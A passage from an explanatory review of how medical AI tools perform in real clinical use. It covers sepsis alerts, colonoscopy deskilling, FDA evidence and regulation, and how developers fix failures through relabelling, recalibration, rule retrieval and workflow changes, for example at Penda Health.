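The overall death rate is 3.3 points lower with prompt confirmation, the same difference as in the TREWS study, only because well-staffed shifts answer more of their alerts. This is **confounding**, in which a third factor, here staffing, affects both the response and the outcome. Comparing patients within each kind of shift would remove the false effect, but only if the records included how short-staffed each shift was. Roy Adams told Freethink that the team had tried to control for as many factors as possible. This makes confounding less likely to explain the whole difference, but investigators cannot adjust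 for factors they didn't measure.

Confounding could also hide part of a real benefit. Nurses may go first to the patients who look sickest, and those patients are more likely to die however quickly someone reaches them.

Even without confounding, the study would not show how many lives a hospital saves by installing TREWS. It compared prompt responses to alerts with late or missing ones, in hospitals that all had the system. A hospital deciding whether to buy it needs to know what would happen to patients without any alerts, when staff might still notice many of the same cases.

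There is still little evidence on whether other sepsis alerts improve patient outcomes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of alerts in emergency care, found 11 studies, of which only three measured more than accuracy. One was the TREWS study, one compared results before and after a hospital introduced an alert, and one was a cluster randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand. In the Thai trial, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the other group. This is better evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but only about one patient in 12 received antibiotics within the hour because of the alert, so any effect on deaths would be hard to detect at a single hospital.

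An alert cannot help patients if staff ignore it. Mirugwe reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023.

### Colonoscopy: detection without AI after doctors had used it

Observing a tool in use can also reveal effects on clinicians that a short trial might miss. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer.

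Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others, as part of a randomised trial. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the tool.

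| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

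Two explanations fit the three detection rates equally well. The doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas, with AI making up only half of the loss. In that case, the centres found fewer adenomas even with the software on than they had before buying it. Or the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, in which case AI helped by about three points and nobody lost any skill. (Those three points could themselves be due to chance.)

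The patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues note that the later patients included more men and received more sedation, which would normally raise detection. But the later patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 compared with 62, which would tend to lower detection because people aged 60 or over were more than twice as likely to have an adenoma found.

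Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. But the adjustment only separated patients under 60 from those 60 or over, so it could miss a shift from 75-year-olds to 62-year-olds. The investigators also did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, or how long the doctors spent looking.

Other results are hard to interpret. Doctors found advanced adenomas at about the same rate per examination in both periods, which would fit if they were mainly missing small growths, but they found fewer than 50 in each period. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Part of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

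A longer, single-centre study by Okumura and colleagues, described in the 2025 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, found no such decline. The team followed doctors for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. Detection without AI improved among doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% and stayed about the same among the others. But the team included developers of the software, and an improvement over three years could have causes other than AI. The editorial says the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, although everyone in that study was highly experienced.

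If the Polish effect is real, it may come from a change in attention rather than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was also looking for polyps. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool reliably handles one part of the examination, doctors may shift their effort to other parts. They see this as dangerous only if hospitals let the unaided skill decline, so they recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of results with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

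The possibility also matters for interpreting published trials. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors in those trials used AI on some patients and became less attentive with the rest, the control group would have received worse care than patients in a hospital without AI. In the Polish data, the detection rate with AI was three points higher than the rate without it after the software arrived, but three points lower than the rate before the software arrived. Investigators could avoid the problem by randomising some doctors to work without AI throughout and measuring every doctor's detection rate beforehand.

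### Decision support in primary care

In October 2026, *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* brought together studies of AI that clinicians had used with real patients. Its authors searched for studies published from 2011 to 2025, too early to include the Kenyan trial of patient outcomes. They found only ten that met their criteria, and five of these were randomised trials with clear comparisons of how many patients reached a particular outcome:

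| What the AI did | Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read electrocardiograms for signs of a weak heart | New diagnoses | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Searched records for signs of dementia | New diagnoses | 10.3% | 12.4% |
| Prompted clinicians to offer HIV prevention | Patients starting this care | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Supported care for children with asthma | Flare-ups | 12% | 15% |
| Matched patients in pain with similar past cases | Clinically important gain in function | 59.7% | 70.3% |

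Only the first and last differences were statistically significant, and the last favoured usual care. Diagnoses did rise, to 15.4%, in a third group of clinics that combined the dementia software with a patient questionnaire, but the software's contribution can't be separated from the questionnaire's.

Only the asthma and pain trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither showed a benefit. The asthma trial had 184 children, too few to show whether the tool helped or harmed them. Its confidence interval runs from 63% lower odds of a flare-up to almost twice the odds. The pain trial had 724 adults, but physiotherapists made little use of the tool, mainly to support what they already did. The loss in function was also smaller than the investigators had defined in advance as clinically important. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the advice itself was harmful.

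Unusable photographs were a problem in Australian glaucoma screening, as in the retinopathy programmes. The software detected 65% of glaucoma cases among participants with usable photographs, but only 277 of the 414 participants had them. If glaucoma was equally common among the other 137 and nobody followed them up, the programme would have found about 43% of all cases.

The reviewers could not draw conclusions about safety because few studies were designed to measure harms such as false alarms, overdiagnosis or misplaced reassurance. They also cautioned against treating every rejected recommendation as a failure, since a clinician may have information the model lacks.

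### How many marketed devices have clinical evidence

The most quoted figures on this question come from *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), which examined every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
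| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed paper from such a trial | 12 | 0.9% |
| A patient outcome as the main endpoint | 3 | 0.2% |

Even the 34 trials were mostly small and about accuracy. Twenty-five had 500 participants or fewer, and 28 used diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for patients' health as the main endpoint. Only nine reported results for any subgroup of patients, such as women or older people. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. Radiology had only three trials for its 1,059 devices.

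These counts are minimums, because the method misses many studies. To find trials, Abulibdeh and colleagues used a program that collected registration numbers from the summaries the FDA publishes when it clears a device. A trial started after clearance, for example by a university, would not normally appear there. They also ran an automated search of the medical literature for the device's name together with words such as "mortality", which could miss papers that described the software without naming the product. The paper's abstract describes all 34 trials they found as prospective, but a table lists four as retrospective.

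Another count suggests that the linkage misses many prospective studies. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the FDA's summaries of 691 devices cleared by 2023. It found 49 prospective studies, six of them randomised trials. That is about 7% of devices, compared with the 2.5% that had a registered trial in the later census, which covered nearly twice as many devices. Many companies evidently described a prospective study without giving a registration number.

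The 0.9% figure for published papers counts only papers from the registered trials, not everything researchers have published about the devices. When the European team searched by product, they found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 66% of radiology AI tools, though most of those papers were about accuracy.

Still, any studies the census missed are unlikely to change the main finding. Even if it missed nine of every ten devices tested on patient outcomes, the true number would be 30, or about 2%.

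A more serious objection is that the denominator includes devices that don't need an outcome trial. Accuracy can be enough for software that measures the angle of a knee on an X-ray, which surgeons already do by hand. A trial of pain or walking distance would be a very expensive way to check that measurement. Outcome trials are more important for software that tells a doctor whom to treat.

Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort all the devices by risk or by how independently the software operates, so their census can't show what share of the devices that need an outcome trial have had one. They also did not compare these devices with devices without AI, for which the evidence may be just as limited.

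### Recalls

Recalls also provide evidence after release. According to Mirugwe's summary of a 2025 study by Lee, Kramer and colleagues, companies had recalled 60 of the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Some devices were recalled more than once, bringing the total to 182 recalls. Most of the recalls concerned diagnostic errors, and 43% came within a year of authorisation.

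Early recalls suggest that some faults were present from the start, and a test under ordinary conditions might have caught them. But many of the devices were new, and a device that has been on sale for a year can't yet have had a recall in its third year. The 43% therefore probably overstates the share of recalls that happen in the first year, and the 6% understates the share of devices that will eventually be recalled.

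A recall doesn't mean that patients were harmed, because companies may recall software to correct it as well as to withdraw it. The absence of a recall doesn't show that a tool helps patients, because a fall in sensitivity at one hospital can easily go unnoticed, and a company has no reason to recall a tool that works as designed but helps nobody.

### What regulators ask before sale

Most AI devices enter the US market through a route called 510(k), including 668 of the 691 devices in the count. This route requires the company to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale, known as the predicate. A new kind of device with no predicate can go through a route called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. Both require the company to show that the device itself is safe and effective.

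Suppose a company sells software that finds bleeding on brain scans, and a rival develops a similar product for the same use. The rival can test its model on several hundred stored scans and show that its sensitivity and specificity are about as good. That is reasonable evidence that the two products do the same job. But if nobody tested whether the first one helped patients, the comparison can't show that the second one does. A third company can then use the second product as its predicate, and its evidence will have the same gap.

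*FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 68.6% of devices had a retrospective clinical analysis and 8.6% had a formal clinical trial. For the other 22.8%, companies reported no clinical testing and relied on the device's similarity to its predicate.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation from every manufacturer, who can often base it on existing data and published studies instead of a new trial. The EU's AI Act adds further duties. Mirugwe considers it the most demanding regime before sale, but notes that it does not yet specify trials of patient outcomes. A tool can therefore be certified well before there is evidence of how it affects care. Prof. Valmed, for example, had its CE mark before the ALLIANCE trial reported any results.

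### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI makes the usual comparison with a predicate harder. A program that finds bleeding on scans gives one kind of answer, whereas a chatbot can answer an almost unlimited range of questions and may word its answer differently each time. In August 2026, the FDA asked for ideas in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It stressed that the document is not even draft guidance and does not change policy.

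Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a grid for judging risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and by the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. The FDA suggests that companies could need more evidence as the risk rises, both before and after the device goes on sale.

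The agency also suggests assessing the software with tests like those for medical students, comparing it with average clinicians, and monitoring it for decline after launch, according to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Such tests could cover many more situations than a single accuracy study. However, medical students must also treat patients under supervision before they can practise alone. An exam taken by the software without users would also miss the difficulties that members of the public had with chatbots in the British experiment, where exam scores were a poor guide to users' results.

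The most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before it is sold, and rely more on monitoring afterward. The FDA is considering whether it could do this, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Monitoring can catch a rise in false alarms or a fall in accuracy if someone checks the device's outputs against the correct answers. It is much worse at showing whether patients benefit, as the TREWS and colonoscopy studies demonstrate.

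Introducing medical AI would be much safer if companies had to roll out each device to hospitals in random order. If 40 hospitals want a tool and the maker can install it in only 20 this year, choosing the 20 by lottery adds little burden and makes the other 20 a fair comparison group.

Covington notes that the paper does not settle which generative AI products count as medical devices, what evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid fits the FDA's existing risk classes. A company that builds on another firm's model would have to evaluate its own finished product, but the FDA is still asking how that company should detect and handle changes to the underlying model.

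The FDA received more than 500 public comments, with "competing views" on how it should proceed, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health providers and device companies all commented. Formal rules could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came only years later.

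### How much proof to require before sale

Mirugwe wants regulators to require prospective external validation in patients from varied places and backgrounds before authorising a model. This would establish clinical validity before sale, but not necessarily clinical utility. Mirugwe accepts that regulators may need to phase the requirement in.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose testing in three steps. Before clearance, a company would test its tool on varied stored data. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of safety and usability in at least 500 people in ordinary care. After clearance, it would have to run a trial of at least 2,000 people at several centres, with patient outcomes as the endpoint. They sharply criticise the FDA for clearing untested devices, but their largest trial would still come after the product is on sale.

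A fixed minimum of 2,000 patients is too small when outcomes are rare. A trial with 1,000 patients in each group has a good chance of detecting a fall in bad outcomes from 20% to 15%. But in clinics like the Kenyan ones, the tool would have to cut treatment failure from 2% to about 0.6% for the trial to have a similar chance of detecting the effect, so the trial would probably be inconclusive even if the tool worked.

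The main arguments against demanding more proof are delay and cost. A prospective study at several hospitals has to work with different record systems and routines, and Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the version under test may be obsolete before the trial ends. Start-ups often depend on investors who reward FDA clearance rather than evidence of benefit, so some might run out of money before a trial finishes. Waiting can also hurt patients. MASAI's final cancer results came more than three years after the last women enrolled. If the software had been kept out of use until then, overstretched screening programmes would have missed a large reduction in workload.

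When the FDA (2026) announced the discussion paper, it linked the paper to the Trump administration's priority of using AI to bring medical products to market faster.

But some trials are quick. The Kenyan trial enrolled nearly 9,700 patients in about four months. It was fast because the software was already running in the clinics and the outcome took only 14 days to appear. A trial of sepsis alerts could also be quick, since most patients die or recover within weeks. Delay is a much stronger objection to trials of cancer screening, where the important outcomes take years.

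Kolbinger and Kather proposed in 2025 that investigators match the design of a study to the risk of the tool. This avoids the choice between demanding a trial for every device and demanding one for none. The FDA's grid rests on a similar idea but leaves the required studies open. They might look something like this:

| Tool | Before sale | After sale |
|---|---|---|
| Measures the heart on a scan, with an outline the doctor can check | Agreement with experts at several hospitals | Regular spot checks |
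| Moves urgent scans to the front of the queue | Silent test at several hospitals | Waiting times for everyone, including patients it moved back |
| Warns staff about sepsis | Silent test and a small study of how staff respond | Introduction in random order, with deaths as an outcome |
| Chooses a treatment without a clinician | Randomised trial | Continued monitoring for rare harms |

The risk is hard to judge correctly. Crowell & Moring give a health risk score as an example of a purely informational output, at the low end of the FDA's scale. Yet the survival model in the radiotherapy example also gave only a risk score, and 20 more patients died after the hospital used it to decide whom to treat. The other side of the grid, which covers the consequences of an incorrect output, would not have revealed the danger either, because that model's predictions were correct. A regulator would do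 better to ask what clinicians will do differently because of the output, and to require a randomised comparison whenever they will withhold a treatment.

Promises of later studies also need enforcement. Once a product is on sale, its maker has little to gain from a trial that might show it doesn't work, particularly if insurers pay for it anyway. Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest that insurers should pay for a tool according to its demonstrated benefit instead of its regulatory status. Hospitals could then get promising tools early, and companies would have a financial reason to finish the trials.

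## How clinical findings change the data, labels and training

When a tool fails in clinical use, its developers have to find out why before they can improve it. Retraining the model is one possible remedy, but it would not have helped in LungIMPACT, where patients still had to wait for a scan.

### Sorting failures by cause

Developers and clinicians can work through the failures in a loop:

1. Staff collect failures from clinical use, including missed cases, false alarms and correct alerts that nobody acted on.
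2. Clinicians review each failure, looking at the original image or record as well as the model's output.
3. They assign it to a cause.
4. Developers choose a remedy that fits the cause.
5. They revise the data, labels, model or workflow.
6. They test the revised tool on patients who played no part in the revision, then start collecting failures again.

Missed cases are the hardest to collect, because staff rarely re-examine patients the model has cleared. To find missed cases, staff have to check a random sample of these patients or search later records for those who turned out to be ill.

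As an invented example, suppose a screening programme finds 100 patients with diabetic retinopathy whom its model had cleared. Specialists review the photographs and sort them into four groups:

| Missed cases | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | One clinic's camera takes dim, blurred photographs | Repair or replace the camera, or collect training images from it if it has to stay |
| 25 | Graders had labelled many similar eyes in the training set as healthy | Have specialists regrade those eyes, then retrain |
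| 20 | The patients have a form of the disease that is rare in the training set | Collect more examples, probably from other hospitals, then retrain |
| 15 | The scores were just under the threshold | Lower the threshold or recalibrate the model |

The specialists can check these explanations by having the eye photographed again with a better camera. If the model now flags the patient, the first photograph was at fault. If the new photograph is sharp and the model still clears the patient, the specialists need to look for another cause.

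Adding all 100 photographs to the training set and retraining the model without sorting them first would achieve little. The model can't learn what damage looks like from a photograph too blurred to show any, though it might learn to associate blur with disease. The 25 correct labels would be outnumbered by perhaps thousands of wrong ones. Twenty examples of a rare form may be too few to learn from, and for the last 15 patients, only the threshold needs to change.

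Relabelling everything would also take a lot of specialists' time. If three specialists each spend a minute on every photograph, regrading a training set of 100,000 takes 5,000 hours, while regrading only the 4,000 that resemble the mislabelled ones takes 200. A retrained model may also behave differently on any patient, so the programme would have to repeat all its tests, whereas after repairing a camera it would mainly have to check the new photographs.

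Some developers want to automate the response to a falling score. *ReclAIm* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that monitors medical imaging models. In one example, the user instructs it to compare a model's current results with those from its original test, and to fine-tune the model (continue its training on new data) if the current results are significantly worse. Automatic fine-tuning could save a lot of work when a hospital buys a new scanner. But if the score fell because new graders were mislabelling the images, fine-tuning on their labels would train the model to repeat their mistakes.

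### Wrong labels

Labels can be wrong because developers chose the wrong thing to predict. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments, and use commercial software to select the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software automatically identified patients in the top 3% of risk scores for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8.

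The developers had trained the model to predict healthcare costs, which the health system used as a measure of need. But because access to care is unequal, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The model could therefore predict costs well and still underestimate how much help Black patients needed.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their training label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

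| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

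Doctors made many of the final decisions about who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

The new label is also imperfect, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record. Obermeyer and colleagues also did not test whether patients selected with the new label would benefit more from the programme.

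Labels can also be wrong because experts miss things. For its 2016 retinopathy model, Google had used the majority vote of several graders as the right answer. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues instead had three retina specialists grade each image separately and then discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Before the discussion, the specialists' majority vote had found only 88.1% of the images they later agreed showed moderate or worse disease.

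A separate panel of three ophthalmologists graded the same images, and a specialist worked out why the panel's majority vote differed from the consensus in 193 cases. The ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, in 36% of these cases. Image artefacts, such as marks left by dust on the lens, caused another 20% of the differences.

The specialists regraded only 3,737 development images, while the training set had more than 1.6 million. The team used the regraded images to choose the model's settings, not to train it. For moderate or worse disease, AUROC measured against the consensus grades rose from 0.942 to 0.986. This gain can't be credited entirely to better labels, because the team also used more training images, a newer type of network and sharper images.

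A comparison of image resolutions shows the value of the consensus grades more clearly. When the team scored the model on mild or worse disease against the majority vote, raising the resolution improved AUROC by less than 1%. Against the consensus grades, it raised AUROC from 0.952 to 0.984. A microaneurysm might fill one pixel or less at the old resolution and about seven at the new one. With only the majority vote, the team could easily have concluded that resolution hardly mattered.

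Language models have recently become another source of wrong labels. MedCalc-Bench is a public set of about 11,000 questions that ask a model to calculate a medical score from a patient's notes. Its makers used GPT-4 to extract the facts from the notes. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 27% of the test labels are wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes.

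Ye and colleagues had a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recalculate each label five times without seeing the original, and accepted an answer only if at least four runs agreed. Doctors then worked out the answers to 50 questions on which the old and new labels disagreed strongly. Their answers matched the new label on 74% of these questions and the old one on 20%. On questions that doctors had answered, a model trained on the new labels scored 13.5 percentage points higher than one trained on the old labels.

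This uses doctors' time efficiently, but it can't find questions on which both AI models made the same mistake. The new labels were also wrong on about a quarter of the 50 questions, though these were probably harder than average.

### New images and rare diseases

If a model performs badly with a particular device, developers can collect images from that device for training. *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening* describes a model that had never been trained on images from a device called the J8. The researchers added J8 images to the training set in stages and tested each version on other J8 images. The model improved until further images made little difference, which is when developers can stop adding them. The researchers also needed fewer women with precancer when they added more women from the other groups, which is useful because precancer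 cases are harder to find.

Developers can continue training an existing model on new data instead of starting from scratch. *Integrated image-based deep learning and language models for primary diabetes care* describes a retinopathy model that its developers trained first on standard photographs and then on images from portable cameras.

Another option is to make the new images look like the old ones. *Enhancing AI-based diabetic retinopathy diagnosis through universal cross-camera image adaptation* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on photographs of the same eyes taken with a portable and a desktop camera. Converting the images to a common style raised the model's accuracy on portable photographs from 75.9% to 79.2% when it was trained on both original and converted images, but lowered it to 69.7% when it was trained only on converted images.

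The paired photographs also show why it helps to find the cause first. Without any conversion, the model was right on 77.8% of the desktop photographs, only about two percentage points more than on the portable ones. Most of its errors on readable photographs therefore had little to do with the camera. The camera may have caused more problems by producing unreadable images, since both photographs were readable in only 555 of the 732 pairs.

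A different base model can sometimes reduce the need for new data. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, researchers trained models to classify tumours on microscope slides from one scanner and tested them on slides from another. Several models became noticeably less accurate, but two, TITAN and UNI-v2, did well whichever scanner supplied the training slides.

Developers often do not know how many new examples they need of a disease that is rare in the training set. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* describes a model that outlines the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina. The model worked well on healthy eyes but much less well on eyes with macular degeneration. The researchers did not know how many annotated scans they would need for each stage of the disease, or how to retrain the model without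 making it worse on healthy eyes. The programme in the invented screening example would have the same problem with the 20 rare cases. The programme should mix the new examples with the old ones and check that the model still finds ordinary retinopathy.

### The moment of prediction

A model may give the right answer too late to be useful, as Epic's first sepsis model often did. Developers can respond by changing which moments in a patient's care a model learns from. Adding more records of the same kind would not have solved the problem with Epic's model.

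Suppose the training data have one row per patient per hour, and a row counts as positive if the patient meets the criteria for sepsis within the next 12 hours. A doctor orders antibiotics for one patient at 14:00, and the patient meets the criteria at 18:00. The rows for 15:00, 16:00 and 17:00 count as positive and contain the antibiotic order, so the model can learn to rely on the order.

To make the model useful earlier, the developers could delete every row after the first sign that staff suspected sepsis. They could also replace the 18:00 label with a panel's judgement of when treatment should have started. AUROC would probably fall, because the deleted rows were the easiest. The developers would have to test the old and new models on the remaining rows to find out whether the new one is better.

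Developers can also keep the same model but change when it runs. Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic network, first tried running AI Consult only when a patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Korom and colleagues report that after several attempts, Penda settled on running the check whenever a clinician finished a field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis. An earlier check would have had too little information to give useful advice.

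### Recalibration

If a model ranks patients well but its risks are too high or too low, developers can correct the risks without retraining it. A common formula has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

**logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)**

Here *p* is the original risk, *p′* is the corrected one, and logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Changing *a* moves all the predicted risks up or down. A value of *b* below 1 brings high and low risks closer together. Developers estimate *a* and *b* from recent patients whose outcomes they know, usually with logistic regression.

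As an invented example, a hospital checks a model on 1,200 patients:

| Original risk | Patients | Patients with the disease | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 900 | 100 | 11% |
| 80% | 300 | 100 | 33% |

The best values are *a* = −1.39 and *b* = 0.5. A risk of 80% means odds of 4, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Multiplying that by *b* gives 0.69, and adding *a* gives −0.69, which corresponds to odds of 0.5 and a risk of 33%.

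If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is at least 20%, they treat all 1,200 patients under the original model, 1,000 of whom are healthy, and the net benefit is −0.042. After recalibration, they treat only the 300 patients in the second row, and net benefit rises to +0.042 while AUROC stays the same.

In the screening example, recalibration would help with the 15 near-misses if the model had been understating everyone's risk. If its risk estimates were already correct, the programme could catch these patients only by accepting more false alarms. If a lower threshold found all 15 but also flagged 300 more healthy people, 4.8% of the newly flagged people would have the disease. The change would be worthwhile only if the programme were willing to refer someone with a risk below 4.8%.

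Recalibration can be dangerous when the model has already changed treatment. If developers recalibrated the heart-attack model described earlier to match the lower risk of patients on the drug, doctors might stop prescribing the drug.

### Supplying the current rule

A language model may fail only because it doesn't know a fact. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 language models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as who qualifies for a subsidised medicine or a funded vaccine. Each model answered every question once without the text of the relevant rule and once with it.

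Unaided accuracy ranged from 51.5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. Epstein then compared each model's two answers to the same question, leaving out questions that did not suit the comparison. In 791 pairs, at least one answer was wrong:

| Unaided | With the rule | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 684 (86%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 81 (10%) |
| Right | Wrong | 26 (3%) |

All 28 models were wrong on a question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation when they answered unaided, and 25 of them gave the old Australian rule. All 28 were right when given the new rule. Developers could retrain the models on the new rule, but they would have to retrain them after the next change too, so it makes more sense to have the software look up the rule each time. When Epstein let ten of the models search the web, all ten improved, reaching 84% to 95%.

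A real product might do worse than these models did with the rule, because Epstein gave them the exact passage the answer came from. A product could retrieve an outdated rule, or one for a different group of patients. For some questions, the passage also stated a key part of the answer word for word. On the other questions, giving the models the rule still corrected 81% of the failures.

Giving a model the rule does not fix errors of reasoning. On one question, the rule applied "unless there are exceptional circumstances", but 13 of the 28 models still answered that no exception applied. A developer might need a better model for such questions, or software that passes them to a person.

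The test itself caused some of the failures. In an early version, models were wrong both times in 168 pairs, often because they had worded a correct answer differently from the answer key. After Epstein gave the models a list of options for the affected questions, the number fell to 77, although choosing from a list is also easier. Epstein had also taken one answer, about preventing the return of rheumatic fever, from an outdated source, and nineteen models lost the point for giving the current rule. Training on that answer key would have taught them the old rule. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote all the answers alone, and nobody has independently reviewed them yet.

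### AI Consult: changing the alerts and the rollout

Penda made most of its improvements to AI Consult without training a new model. The first version, released in February 2024, gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

Penda's own team reviewed 100 cases from that version and found no unsafe advice. A larger review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by Agweyu and colleagues, covers 1,469 records from July to September 2024. Physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them, and clinicians had left their notes unchanged in 62%. If harmful advice had been that common in the cases Penda sampled from, the chance of finding none in 100 would have been about one in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably judged harm by different standards.

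Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 and kept adjusting it during testing and the first month of use.

| What Penda noticed | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Clinicians often didn't ask for advice | The software checks every visit automatically |
| Closing a red alert set off another check while the clinician was still typing | Closing an alert no longer starts a check |
| Too many red alerts concerned missing details of the patient's history | The model's instructions became more lenient |
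| Clinicians waited because they didn't know whether an alert was coming | A green tick appears when there is no problem |
| The software became slow when many clinicians used it at once | Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds |

Some problems appeared only in the clinics. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) mentions alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. Penda also judged a fast model more useful than a slower one that reasons better, because advice that arrives after the decision is hard to act on.

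Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved. For comparison, it also ran the software in the background for clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. At first, 35 to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, which suggests that clinicians who could see the alerts often ignored them.

Penda then began coaching the clinicians who had the tool. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained how they used the tool, and managers showed clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. Penda also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had collected the medicines.

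The share of visits that ended in red fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, but stayed at 45 to 50% without it. But among the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved, the rate rose again towards the end of the study.

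The tool also reduced treatment errors more after the first month than during it, by 12.7% compared with 4.3%. The confidence intervals overlap, so part of that difference may be due to chance. Penda improved the software and coached clinicians at about the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A trial could separate the two effects by giving every clinician the tool and coaching only a random half.

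A clinician might clear an alert just by writing a fuller note, so fewer red alerts don't necessarily mean better care. But the colours had some connection with quality, since independent physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment check was red and 34% of those where it was green.

### KnowBench: edits as a score and as training data

Some developers collect failures automatically by recording how clinicians edit a model's drafts. In September 2026, *KnowBench* (Kang and Zhang, 2026) proposed using these edits to compare products. Kang and Zhang work at Knowtex, a company whose AI writes notes of medical visits. Their measure, "effort reduction", is the share of a draft's text that remains in the note the clinician signs. If a clinician deletes ten words from a 500-word draft, the score is 98%. Adding 50 words also takes work but doesn't change the score.

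Kang and Zhang report a score of 97.99% across more than one million signed notes, with scores ranging from 96.8% in primary care and psychology to 98.9% in nephrology. Knowtex uses every correction to train its models.

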